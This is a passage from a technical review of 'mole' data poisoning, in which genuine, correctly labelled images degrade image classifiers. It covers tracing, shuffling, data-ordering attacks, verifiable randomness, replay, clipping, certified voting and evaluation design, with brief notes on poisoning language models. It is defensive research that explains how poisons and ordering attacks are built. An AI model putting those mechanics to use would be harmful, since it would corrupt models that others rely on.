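| Gradient matching, correct labels | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 minutes |
| Gradient matching, correct labels | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 minutes |

These results are excellent, but they depend on a clean division between poison and innocent data. In a mole attack, ordinary truck images also train the model to predict "truck", but more weakly. If the method started from a car misclassified as a truck, it would probably clear the frogs, horses and cars. It would then have trouble clearing any large group of trucks, since forgetting them would make the model less confident in "truck". On the full CIFAR-10 training set, it might flag all 5,000 trucks as poison. On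 the poison batch alone, flagging every truck would be correct, because the moles are the only trucks there.

Both tracing methods are also meant to identify images that should have been left out of the training set, but the offline moles did harm only when they arrived together. A log of which images arrived in which update may therefore be more useful than an influence score. If the defender saves the model after every update, testing the saved versions in order will show when the model began to misclassify dogs. The confusion matrix will show that it mistakes them for cats, so the defender can then inspect the cat images in that update.

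*Traceprop* (2026) moves towards this kind of record-keeping by linking influence estimates to records of where the data came from. Scoring individual images is still hard, though. When *Traceprop* tested TRAK, an established method, on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the correlation between TRAK's predictions and the actual results of retraining was only 0.029.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, trace a misclassified input to the participants who caused the error rather than to individual images. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only the resulting updates. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) points out that tracing methods for this setting typically require the developer to have stored gradient information during training. Tracing mole photographs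 to their supplier would also be useful, although the supplier could truthfully reply that every photograph was genuine and correctly labelled.

### Missing test images and hidden subgroups

The class test needs trusted images of every old class, which a continual learner may not have. In the mole experiments, the replay methods ended up with only 20 images per class. With that few, a class would have to lose about 30 points to trigger the alarm. The learner also trains on those images, so they aren't held out, and it may still recognise them after it has started to fail on others. Setting some aside for testing would leave fewer for replay. Where privacy rules forbid storing any images, the defender would need to collect new ones or use a public collection that resembles the old data.

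Damage to part of a class can also be hard to detect. Suppose 5% of the dogs belong to a breed that looks a little like a cat, and an attacker chooses moles that make the model fail on all of them. Accuracy on dogs falls by 5 points. The check would usually detect this drop with 1,000 test dogs but would probably miss it with 100, only five of which would belong to that breed. The defender could test important subgroups separately, but each needs its own test images, and nobody can list every subgroup an attacker might choose. Wisdom and colleagues measured only whole classes, so it is unknown how precisely moles can target part of a class.

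Tracing also can't begin until someone notices a failure. A trial copy can reveal the failure before the model goes into service, but damage that passes the class test may go unnoticed until users complain. By then, a continual learner may have deleted the images responsible. The defender could still go back to a version saved before the attack, but would lose everything the model has learned since.

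## Can training be arranged so that undetected moles do little harm?

Inspecting images, testing batches and checking each class before accepting an update all depend on someone noticing a problem. A defender can also organise training so that undetected moles do little damage. The offline experiment shows that this is possible, since the same moles did no harm in normal training. Wisdom and colleagues also point out that shuffling the data avoids the attack.

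### Why shuffling works

Training settles roughly when the gradients of all the images cancel out. The moles still push the boundary towards the cars, but the cars push it back. In the earlier example, the 100 moles had a combined error of 88 on the car score, compared with 2 for the 100 ordinary cars in the poison batch. At the same error of 0.02 each, CIFAR-10's 5,000 cars would have a combined error of 100, which is enough to hold the boundary in place.

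Shuffling keeps the two sides close to balance at every step. The ResNets in the offline experiment trained on batches of 512 images. A random batch from the full dataset contains about one mole and 51 cars, while each of the attack's two steps uses about 50 moles. The chance that a random batch contains ten or more moles is about one in ten million.

The defender has to shuffle the new images together with the old ones. Shuffling only the poison batch doesn't help, because the moles are still the only trucks in it. A full pass over the old and new data takes about 100 steps instead of two, which is little extra compute for a model of this size. Even full shuffling can't help if the attacker supplies a large share of the whole dataset. Someone who added 5,000 new car-like trucks to CIFAR-10 would probably shift the boundary regardless of the order of the images.

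### Attacks on the order of the data

The protection disappears if an attacker can interfere after the shuffle. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) poisoned networks with genuine, correctly labelled data by controlling the order in which it reached the training program. The attacker's code could sit in the operating system, the disk or the sampling software. It monitors the first pass through the data and trains a separate small network. After that, it ranks the images by that network's loss and delivers them in the order the attacker chooses.

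A two-step example shows why order matters at all. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two batches at the starting weights θ. The first step moves the weights to θ − ηg₁. By then the second batch's gradient has changed to about g₂ − ηH₂g₁, where H₂ describes how that gradient responds when the weights move. After both steps the weights are approximately

θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

Swapping the batches changes only the last term, which becomes η²H₁g₂. For N batches, the general form is

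θ − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼgₖ + smaller terms, with *k* running over the batches before *j*

The order of a fixed set of batches therefore has an effect proportional to the square of the step size η, which is usually small. The choice of training images matters more because it changes the first sum. A mole attack works mainly through that sum, by adding a batch whose gradients don't cancel.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this account. The table shows the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 that reached 90.5% in normal training. In the "whole batches" columns, the attacker could only reorder ready-made random batches. In the "single images" columns, the attacker chose which images went into each batch. "Redrawn" means that the data had new random batches, crops and rotations on every pass, while "fixed" means that the attacker kept reusing the data from the first pass.

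| Order, by loss | Whole batches, fixed | Whole batches, redrawn | Single images, fixed | Single images, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to high | 79.1% | 90.3% | 30.1% | 10.7% |
| High to low | 79.7% | 89.4% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| From both ends inwards | 78.2% | 89.6% | 28.9% | 10.6% |
| From the middle outwards | 78.7% | 90.2% | 26.1% | 35.2% |

Rearranging whole batches lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points when the batches were fixed, but only by about a point or less when they were redrawn. Even the larger loss may have little to do with order. With fixed batches, the network was trained on the same crops and rotations on every pass, and its training accuracy rose above 99%, which suggests overfitting. Shumailov and colleagues report no run with fixed batches in random order, so the effect of order can't be separated from the effect of fixing the batches.

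Redrawing the data gave almost no protection once the attacker could choose which images went together. A mole batch depends on that choice, so a defender has to control which images go into each batch as well as the order of the batches.

In another experiment, Shumailov and colleagues planted a backdoor without showing the network its trigger. They worked out the gradient that a batch of triggered images would produce, sampled 300 batches of ordinary images, and trained on the batch with the closest gradient. When the attacker had access to the victim's gradients and the trigger covered 30% of the picture, the backdoor worked on 91% (± 13) of test images. It worked on 56% when the attacker had only a stand-in model, and a different trigger, nine white lines, did much worse. This is probably the published attack most similar to moles. It suggests that an attacker could pick genuine images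 by their gradients instead of their off-class probabilities, and images picked this way might get past a filter built for moles.

Normal training after an attack may not repair the damage quickly. An attack that ordered batches from low loss to high for one pass, ten passes into training, left accuracy 3 points lower at pass 100, although every other pass used random order. The offline mole attack is much shorter, however, lasting only two steps.

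### Proving that the order was random

Shumailov and colleagues compare training to cryptography, which also fails if someone tampers with its random numbers. They want developers to be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. Testing the numbers may not be enough. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes a tampered random number generator that standard NIST tests, at their default settings, can barely distinguish from a sound one. That attack targeted a method for certifying a model's robustness, but the same kind of tampering could affect batches.

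Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tie the order to the data. They use a hash function, which turns any file into a short number that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. The trainer computes

seed = hash(hash(d₁), hash(d₂), …, hash(dₙ), r)

where d₁ to dₙ are the training examples and *r* is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. A public random number generator turns the seed into an order, which an auditor with the same data can recompute. An attacker can't arrange for particular images to land together, since replacing any image reshuffles everything.

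A dishonest trainer can choose *r* freely, so they could search about four billion values for a harmful training order. By the same calculation as before, the worst batch in all of those orders would contain about 14 of CIFAR-10's 100 truck moles, along with dozens of ordinary trucks. That is far weaker than the real attack, which uses 50 moles per step.

Other schemes prevent the trainer from choosing the randomness used in training. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes the seed from the previous block of a blockchain, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) draws batches with randomness that anyone can verify. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer draws batches using shared randomness, so an auditor can repeat the training.

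The auditor also has to confirm that the trainer followed the order. Choi and colleagues do this by checking whether each saved version of the model fits the most recent data unusually well, which adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. They tested the method on language models, and it can only narrow down when an example was used to the interval between two saved versions. They warn that it can miss a modest amount of extra data added in a few places, so it could miss a mole batch that takes only two gradient steps.

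These schemes also guard against a dishonest trainer, but a mole attacker may be an outsider who supplies pictures. Choi and colleagues extend their method to data that arrives in instalments, with a new seed for each. If an instalment is a mole batch, the proof will correctly show that the trainer shuffled 100 moles among 900 other images.

### What replay can and can't do

A continual learner can't shuffle new data with old data it no longer has. Replay is the nearest substitute, because training on stored car images counteracts the moles' effect on the boundary. Wisdom and colleagues suggest that training on old classes alongside new ones limits how far the network's weights shift. They offer this explanation after the fact, and the methods they compared differ in more than replay, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. SSRE, for example, stores no images but still lost little accuracy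 on the attacked classes. It learned 50 classes in its first task instead of ten, and they suspect that this gave it more robust features.

Replay leaves much of the harm in place. DER still lost about a fifth of its accuracy on the attacked ImageNet-Subset classes. The earlier arithmetic suggests that the stored images are too few to offset the moles. With 2,000 stored images across 100 classes, the learner has only 20 cars. Even if it got all 20 completely wrong, their combined error on the car score would be 20, against 88 for the moles. The defender could repeat the stored cars or give them more weight, but the network would then memorise them, and their errors would return to nearly zero while other cars were still crossing the boundary.

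If the learner fills its memory with trucks from a poisoned batch, its permanent examples of trucks will be moles. The defender should therefore store images from deliveries that have passed a batch test, or at least from several suppliers.

Storing the images takes little space at this scale. Two thousand CIFAR-100 images take up about 6 megabytes uncompressed, and the same number at a typical ImageNet training size take up about 300. But a memory of fixed size holds fewer images of each class as classes are added. With room for 2,000 images, it would hold 20 per class at 100 classes and two at 1,000. Matching the moles' push with ordinary cars at an error of 0.02 would take 4,400 cars, nearly every car in CIFAR-10. In practice the defender would need fewer, since the cars' errors grow as the boundary approaches, but still far more than 20. Privacy rules can prevent the defender from keeping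 even that many. Wisdom and colleagues mention clinical diagnosis as one use of continual learning, and hospitals may not be free to keep old patients' scans.

A defender who has some old data can mix it into each new batch. Mixing the 1,000-image poison batch with 9,000 random old images would spread the moles over about 20 steps, with roughly five moles, 46 ordinary trucks and 51 cars in each. All the moles are still there, so their total push stays roughly the same. Mixing helps because it adds cars, and because training on them can correct the boundary between one small push and the next. Nobody appears to have measured how much old data is enough.

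### Smaller steps and clipped gradients

Lowering the learning rate η makes every gradient step smaller, including the harmful ones. Shumailov and colleagues found that their attacks needed a high enough learning rate. In a toy problem where they fitted a straight line to ordered data, a learning rate ten times larger made the estimates swing much more widely around the right answer.

Their theory is less encouraging about moles. For simple, bowl-shaped losses, they derive a limit on how far training can end up from a good solution. Part of that limit shrinks with smaller steps and longer training, but the part caused by a biased choice of images doesn't depend on the step size in any obvious way. Small steps should therefore help more against badly ordered images than against badly chosen ones.

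A lower learning rate also slows learning from clean images. At a tenth of the rate, one pass over the poison batch moves the boundary about a tenth as far, but the model also learns about a tenth as much from clean new images. The continual learners made 100 or 200 passes over each task and only one over the poison. If a defender added passes to make up for the slower learning, the moles would get those extra passes as well. A low rate is more useful for just the first pass over a new delivery, with a check of each class before the defender raises it.

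Gradient clipping puts a limit *C* on the length of a gradient:

clipped g = g · min(1, C / ‖g‖)

The defender can clip each image's gradient separately, or clip the average for the whole batch. Clipping each image works best when a few images have enormous gradients, which moles don't. With cross-entropy loss, an image's error vector has a length of at most √2, or about 1.41. The length is 1.24 for the example truck and about 0.03 for an ordinary car with an error of 0.02. A limit low enough to make their gradients similar in size would shrink the gradient of every difficult image in the dataset. The moles' clipped gradients would still point in nearly the same direction and add up.

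Clipping the batch average looks more promising against a short attack. Late in normal training, most images have small errors and the average gradient is short. A batch with 50 moles in it should produce a much longer one, which clipping would cut to ordinary size. The step would still go in the wrong direction, but two steps of ordinary size may not take the model far. An attacker could respond with more batches, and clipping would also slow learning from any honest delivery that looks very new. This argument rests on the earlier arithmetic, and nobody appears to have tested either kind of clipping on moles. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, warn that defences of this type often work against one attack and fail against new ones.

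### Voting among separately trained models

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a given prediction. The proof doesn't depend on what the poison looks like, so it covers moles too. The standard method for image networks, from Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), divides the training set into *k* parts, trains one network on each, and has the networks vote on every test image. Each image is assigned to a part using only its own pixel values, so adding one image never moves the others. The method also sorts each part before training, so the order in which images arrive has no effect.

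The guarantee follows from counting votes. An inserted image goes into one part, so it can change at most one network's vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the prediction therefore withstands

(n₁ − n₂) / 2 insertions, rounded down

with one vote subtracted from the lead if the runner-up would win a tie. Suppose 35 of 50 networks vote "dog" and 10 vote "cat". The lead is 25, so no set of 12 inserted images can change the answer. Removing an image counts in the same way as inserting one.

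Even a unanimous vote can't withstand more than k/2 insertions, so a strong guarantee requires many networks. But adding networks leaves each one with less training data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10.

| Networks | Images for each | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions that half of test images withstand | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
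| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 500 |

The attack with 100 moles is well beyond these guarantees. Fifty networks can never certify a prediction against more than 25 insertions. With 250 networks, the winning class would need a lead of at least 200 votes, which is very rare when the average network is right about a third of the time. The required lead may be even higher, because swapping 100 ordinary trucks for 100 moles counts as 200 changes (100 removals and 100 insertions).

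Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) improve somewhat on the same idea in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. They split the data into smaller pieces and train several networks on each piece. A poison then reaches several networks, but some of them were already voting for the wrong class, so the worst-case damage in the proof is smaller. With 4,000 networks, the share of CIFAR-10 test images correctly classified and certified against 50 insertions rose from 13.6% to 15.8%. They list no CIFAR-10 results for larger attacks.

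A real mole attack would do much less harm than these figures suggest. The proof assumes that every inserted image changes a whole network's vote, and that the attacker can choose a new set of poisons for each test picture. A mole attacker has to use one set for all the dogs or cars, and one extra mole among 1,000 images is unlikely to change a network's vote. Results from language models support this. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), an attack that altered 10% of the training preferences succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against a single model, but less than 3% of the time against 20 models voting together.

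The main weakness on CIFAR-10 is that networks learn badly from a few hundred images. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this is a general limit. It also proposes that voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if each model learns as efficiently as possible from its share of the data. If so, defenders would benefit from models that need less data.

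Levine and Feizi's second method shows how much this could help. It defends only against wrong labels, so it can safely use all the images, without their labels, to learn a common set of features. Each of the 1,000 classifiers then has to learn only a simple rule based on those features. The vote was 89.0% accurate, and for half of the test images it withstood 392 changed labels.

That result doesn't cover moles, because moles would be among the images used to learn the features. If the defender instead took the features from a network trained entirely on trusted data, and divided the images with the rule from the first method, each new image would affect only one classifier and the same vote count would apply to insertions. If the classifiers were about as accurate as Levine and Feizi's, a typical prediction would withstand 100 moles, and even the 200 changes of a swap. Nobody appears to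 have tried this against moles. The median also covers all ten classes, and the vote is probably closer for dogs, the kind of class a mole attacker would choose.

The guarantee requires training every network from scratch on its whole share of the data, so it doesn't apply to a continual learner. If 50 networks each took a share of a new mole batch and trained only on that share, each would get about two moles and no other trucks. All 50 could then shift in the same direction, which would shift the vote.

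### Exact certificates

The vote count assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a network's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many wrong labels each network can tolerate. Their calculation is for infinitely wide networks, an idealisation with a known mathematical solution, using features that another network learned from CIFAR-10.

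Half of the correctly classified test images withstood 219 changed labels with ten networks and 173 with 1,000 networks of the same kind. A defender may therefore not need to split the data into so many parts, which would avoid much of the loss in accuracy. However, the calculation covers only wrong labels, and moles are correctly labelled. A similar count for inserted images would be useful, since it probably takes several moles to change the prediction of a network trained on thousands of other images.

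Sosnin and colleagues study a threat closer to the mole attack. They write poisoning, training and testing as one optimisation problem, and solving it completely gives the worst possible attack. In one version, the attacker can replace a limited number of training examples with anything, including swapping ordinary trucks for moles. The calculation assumes a fixed training order, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can also rearrange the data.

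It is also limited to very small models. Sosnin and colleagues tested models with a single linear layer, on datasets of 80 to 320 training examples with at most ten input features. On one 100-point dataset, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. By contrast, the ResNet-18 in the mole experiments has about 11 million weights and trains on 50,000 images.

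## How should a defence against moles be evaluated?

The first researcher to test a defence on moles will also have to design the test. Comparing accuracy before and after a defended attack isn't enough, because accuracy can change for reasons unrelated to moles. The offline attack is the natural place to start, since each run takes only two gradient steps, so a researcher can repeat it hundreds of times.

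### Six runs from one starting model

The researcher trains one classifier normally and copies it six times, so every run starts from the same weights. One copy gets no further training. The other five each train on one extra batch, with the same settings.

| Run | Extra batch | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | off |
| Control batch | 100 random images from every class | off |
| Undefended attack | 100 moles and 100 random images from each other class | off |
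| Defended attack | the same as in the undefended attack | on |
| Defended clean training | the same as the control batch | on |
| Random removal | the mole batch, minus as many random images as the defence removed | off |

The control batch and the mole batch should share the same 900 images from the other classes, so that if the moles are trucks, the batches differ only in their trucks. Some defences, such as voting, also change how the original classifier trains. To test one of these, the researcher needs a second starting model trained with the defence on.

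Three subtractions give the main results for any class:

harm done by the moles = accuracy after the control batch − accuracy after the undefended attack

harm that remains = accuracy after the control batch − accuracy after the defended attack

cost of the defence = accuracy after the control batch − accuracy after defended clean training

### What the control batch rules out

Wisdom and colleagues report no run in which they replaced the moles with random images. Offline, they compared each attacked model with the same model before the extra training. In continual learning, they compared the attacked model with one that never made the extra training pass. Neither comparison separates harm caused by the moles from harm caused by the extra training itself.

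The difference matters most for the Vision Transformer, which lost accuracy on all classes during the extra training. It trained in batches of 16, so 1,000 extra images meant about 63 gradient steps instead of two. In its worst cases, total accuracy fell by 12.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.2 on Fashion-MNIST. Without a control batch, nobody can tell how much of the attacked class's drop in accuracy came from the extra training itself. A defender who lowered the learning rate might prevent the general drop and appear to have stopped the moles.

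The missing control is less worrying for the ResNets. Most of their 90 class pairs barely changed, even though each run included the same amount of extra training. The damage also shrank once the attacker added enough lower-scoring images, which made the moles more like a random sample of their class. Both results suggest that a control batch would do little harm to a ResNet, but running one would confirm whether that is true.

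An evaluation of a continual learner should include the same control after every task, with random images of the confounding classes in place of the moles. The control would show how much of SSRE's 18% overall loss came from the extra pass.

### What random removal rules out

A filter can reduce the damage just by leaving fewer images to train on. The ResNets trained on 512 images at a time, so a filter that removes 488 of the 1,000 images leaves enough for only one gradient step. That might halve the damage even if the filter chose images at random. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which tests defences against poisoned text, includes a control that removes a random 10% of the examples.

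Random removal is a weak control in the standard mole batch, where every truck is a mole. A rule that deletes all the trucks removes every mole and nothing else, even if it can't tell a mole from an ordinary truck. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with ordinary trucks mixed in, and make the random control remove as many images from each class as the defence did, so that a defence can beat the control only by choosing the right trucks.

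### What a defence costs when there is no attack

Most training data contains no attack, so a defender will have a defence's side effects far more often than its benefits. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 defences against backdoors and found that most of the papers didn't discuss how the defence affects a clean model. It also tested a selection of the defences. On CIFAR-100 with no poison, average accuracy ranged from 3.6% to 82.4% depending on the defence.

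Random images are also an easy test of the harm a defence does by deleting honest images. A harder test is an honest delivery that looks like an attack, such as the first photographs of a new truck. The researcher could imitate this by keeping one recognisable kind of truck out of the original training data and delivering it later. If the defence deletes those images, the researcher should measure how well the model then recognises that kind of truck.

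### The measures

Each run should report:

- **Share of moles found:** the number of moles removed, divided by the number in the batch.
- **Share of removals that were not moles:** the number of other images removed, divided by all removals.
- **Images removed:** the total, and the number from each class.
- **Accuracy of the attacked and confounding classes:** measured separately on held-out images.
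- **Worst class pair:** the pair with the most harm remaining after the defence.
- **Total accuracy:** the average over all classes.
- **Spread over seeds:** how much each result varies when the researcher repeats everything with new random numbers.

Reporting only the share of moles found makes any defence that removes too many images look better than it is. Rejecting the whole batch finds all the moles, but 90% of the removals are ordinary images. In the gradient-matching test by Han and colleagues, EPIC looked as good as SAGE only because the success rate didn't account for the number of images removed, which was over 20 times higher for EPIC.

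Counting every non-mole a filter removes as a mistake can exaggerate its errors. If the attacker takes the 100 trucks that look most like cars, the truck in 101st place counts as an ordinary image, though it is almost as confusing. The researcher could list separately any wrongly removed images that score nearly as high as the moles.

Batch tests and rollbacks don't pick out individual images, so for these defences the researcher should report how many mole batches and how many honest batches trigger an alarm. The researcher should also report running time, because a check that takes longer than retraining the model may be useless. Abad and colleagues found running times in only about 5% of the papers.

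### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. They illustrate a test of a filter on five class pairs, with 100 moles in each batch of 1,000 images. The accuracy columns give the percentage-point change in accuracy on the attacked class, compared with the model with no extra training.

| Class pair (invented) | Control batch | Undefended attack | Random removal | Defended attack | Moles found | Other images removed |
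|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −50 | −47 | −3 | 96 | 12 |
| B | −1 | −30 | −28 | −2 | 91 | 10 |
| C | −2 | −22 | −21 | −3 | 88 | 15 |
| D | −1 | −12 | −12 | −2 | 85 | 9 |
| E | −1 | −46 | −46 | −41 | 14 | 8 |
| Average | −1.2 | −32.0 | −30.8 | −10.2 | 74.8 | 10.8 |

The averages look good. The filter finds three quarters of the moles, and 87% of the images it removes are moles. It cuts the average harm from 30.8 points to 9.0. If the other nine classes don't change, total accuracy falls by only about one point.

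On pair E, however, the filter finds 14 moles and the attacked class still loses 41 points, which is hardly better than with random removal. An attacker who can choose the pair will choose E. A filter with one fixed cutoff could fail this way because the truck moles that damage cars have much lower off-class probabilities than the cat moles that damage dogs.

Averaging over more pairs would further hide the failure. If the researcher added the other 85 pairs of a ten-class dataset and none of them lost anything, the average loss under attack would be under 0.6 points. In the real attack on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, pairs lost an average of 2.7 points with no defence, so reporting only that average could make a worthless defence look excellent.

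### Averages that hide the easy targets

Xu and colleagues found the same problem in their attacks on single aeroplane pictures. The average success rate was 79%, which did not show that 59% of the attacks worked in every trial while 17% usually failed.

They then looked for ways to predict which images are easy to poison without running an attack. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is how often a model gets the image right during normal training:

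EPA(x) = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ [1 if the model is right about x in run m after pass n, otherwise 0]

The CIFAR-10 experiments used M = 100 training runs of N = 40 passes each. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on a picture of a car with an EPA of 0.9988, and 99% of the time on another with an EPA of 0.0275. Among aeroplanes, the success rate was 47% for the 50 pictures with the highest EPA and 94% for the 50 with the lowest.

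The model's confidence at the end of training was a poor substitute for EPA. In one comparison, two groups of aeroplane images both had an average confidence above 0.99, but attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the group with the higher EPA and 91% on the other. For images without a trusted label, Xu and colleagues suggest the dominant prediction score, the share of an image's predictions that went to its most common predicted class. It tracked attack success somewhat less closely than EPA.

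Two further measures depend on which wrong class the attacker wants. The poisoning distance is the smallest single gradient step that makes the clean model give the wrong answer:

δ = the smallest η > 0 for which the model with weights w − ηg classifies x as the attacker's class

Here *w* is the clean model's weights and *g* is the gradient of the loss when *x* has the attacker's label. The second measure calculates a lower limit on the amount of poison needed to keep a model at the weights reached after that step when it also trains on the clean data. For each of the ten classes, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest wrong class to induce with the hardest. Each measure ranked the two correctly for eight of the ten classes.

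Mole attacks need a version of this for class pairs. The simplest would count how often models mistake held-out dogs for cats during normal training, averaged over many runs and passes. A version of the poisoning distance could measure how far the model has to move along the mole batch's gradient before its accuracy on dogs falls by, say, 10 points. Nobody appears to have tried either, and the first would probably make some wrong predictions. Dogs and cats are easy to confuse in both directions, yet the attack on dogs did severe damage while the attack on cats raised accuracy on cats.

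On CIFAR-10, a researcher can test all 90 class pairs rather than predict which ones to test. The control batch is the same for every pair, so this takes three runs per pair, or 540 gradient steps in total. That is less training than six passes through the dataset, though some defences would add much more. With 1,000 classes there are 999,000 pairs, and a researcher would need a way to choose among them. EPA failed as a predictor when Xu and colleagues moved to Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. In one test there, attacks succeeded 66% of the time on the images with the highest EPA and 25% on those with the lowest, the opposite of the expected pattern.

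Xu and colleagues advise people who evaluate attacks to report success on the hardest targets. The easiest targets to attack are the hardest to defend, so a researcher testing a defence should report the pairs that lose most without one. The test should also include some harmless pairs with high off-class probabilities, such as birds that look like deer, to measure how much good data the defence throws away.

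### Seeds and the worst pair

Every result needs several seeds, meaning repeats with a different starting model and different random images. The number depends on how much the results vary. If the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 6 points from seed to seed, about a dozen seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. With a standard deviation of 22.9 points, the same test needs about 165 seeds. Those standard deviations match the ± figures that Wisdom and colleagues give for their worst pairs with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on EuroSAT, although they don't define what the ± figures measure. In Abad and colleagues' ten repeats of one backdoor test, accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them.

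Picking the worst pair adds an error, because the worst of 90 measurements is partly bad luck. This probably explains why Wisdom and colleagues give two figures for their strongest result, 55.1 and 51.6 points. The attacks on dogs and cars did almost equal damage on average. If both results vary by about 6 points, recording the worse one in each trial gives an average of about 54. A researcher can avoid this error by finding the worst pair with one set of seeds and measuring it with another.

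### Settings that change the result

Tests of earlier poisons showed that an attack's success can depend heavily on the setup. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt several published attacks and changed one detail at a time. The *Poison Frogs!* attack succeeded 92% of the time in roughly its original setup, but 51% with more common training methods and 4% against a ResNet-18. A defence tested only in the last setting would appear to work even if it did nothing, because the attack rarely succeeds there anyway.

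The poisoned share of the data was a poor predictor of an attack's strength when Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000. One attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, and another's rose from 6% to 92%. A study of moles should therefore report the number of moles, the batch size and the size of the class the moles came from.

Their remedy was a shared benchmark with fixed models, targets drawn at random from a published seed, and 100 trials for most tests. Its attacks all alter pixels, so it can't be used to test a defence against moles. Researchers could build a similar benchmark for moles by publishing the starting weights and the exact contents of every batch.

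The test should also use a strong attack, and the most damaging number of moles differs between pairs. Planes lost 11.5 points to 100 ship moles, but 26.7 in a combined attack with 200 moles per pair. Coats lost less in the combined attack, 19.9 points instead of 29.3. Wisdom and colleagues list batch size and the length of the original training as untested influences, so a researcher should vary both.

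The source of the moles also matters. In the offline experiment, the classifier had already trained on them, which could change how a filter scores them. A more realistic test would draw them from images the classifier has never seen, and keep a third set of images as the defender's trusted reference. Splitting a small dataset this way weakens the attack, because if the attacker's pool holds 1,000 trucks instead of 5,000, the best 100 are the top 10% instead of the top 2%. A larger dataset would solve this problem and be a better test in any case. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, the filter Meta-Sift left a model with 12.6% accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet it stopped three attacks almost completely and kept accuracy at about 71%.

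Researchers should choose the defence's cutoffs using one group of class pairs and test the defence on different pairs. Otherwise the results show only that some cutoff would have worked for a defender who already knew the attack.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

All these runs use a fixed attack, but a real attacker may know the defence and choose other images. Only about 58% of the defences in Abad and colleagues' review considered such an attacker. Han and colleagues discuss this kind of attacker but don't test their defence against one, and Koh and colleagues' attacks on filters showed how much skipping that test can matter.

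A test with an adaptive attacker should vary at least these conditions:

- **The scorer.** The attacker may use the defender's own scorer, a similar network or an unrelated one. A filter may work only when the two scorers agree, and a result from one scorer doesn't show how it does with the rest.
- **The score level.** The moles should come from several ranges of off-class probability, including ranges that the filter accepts.
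- **The spread over time.** The same number of moles should arrive in one delivery, in several, and over a long period among ordinary images. The researcher should measure the harm against the original model as well as the previous version.

The second condition has a parallel in text. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tests a filter that ranks training examples by their influence on a summarising model. When the experimenters spread the poisons evenly across the influence levels, the filter found 73.8% of them, down from 90.4%. A separate check on finished models still detected every poisoned one. A defender who combines methods should therefore test each one alone and then all of them together, against an attacker who knows about them all.

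An evaluation should also vary how much the defender knows. *Phantom Transfer* tests its defences in a basic setting, where the defender knows only that someone may have poisoned the data, and in an "oracle" setting, where the defender knows the exact method and target. For moles, an oracle defender would know the class pair and the attacker's scorer. If a defence fails in the oracle setting, there is little point in testing it under harder conditions.

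For each condition, the researcher should report both the share of moles found and the harm that remains, because an adaptive attacker's images may pass the filter but be too weak to do any damage. If the attacked class loses no more accuracy than it does after the control batch, the filter has worked, even if it missed every low-scoring mole.
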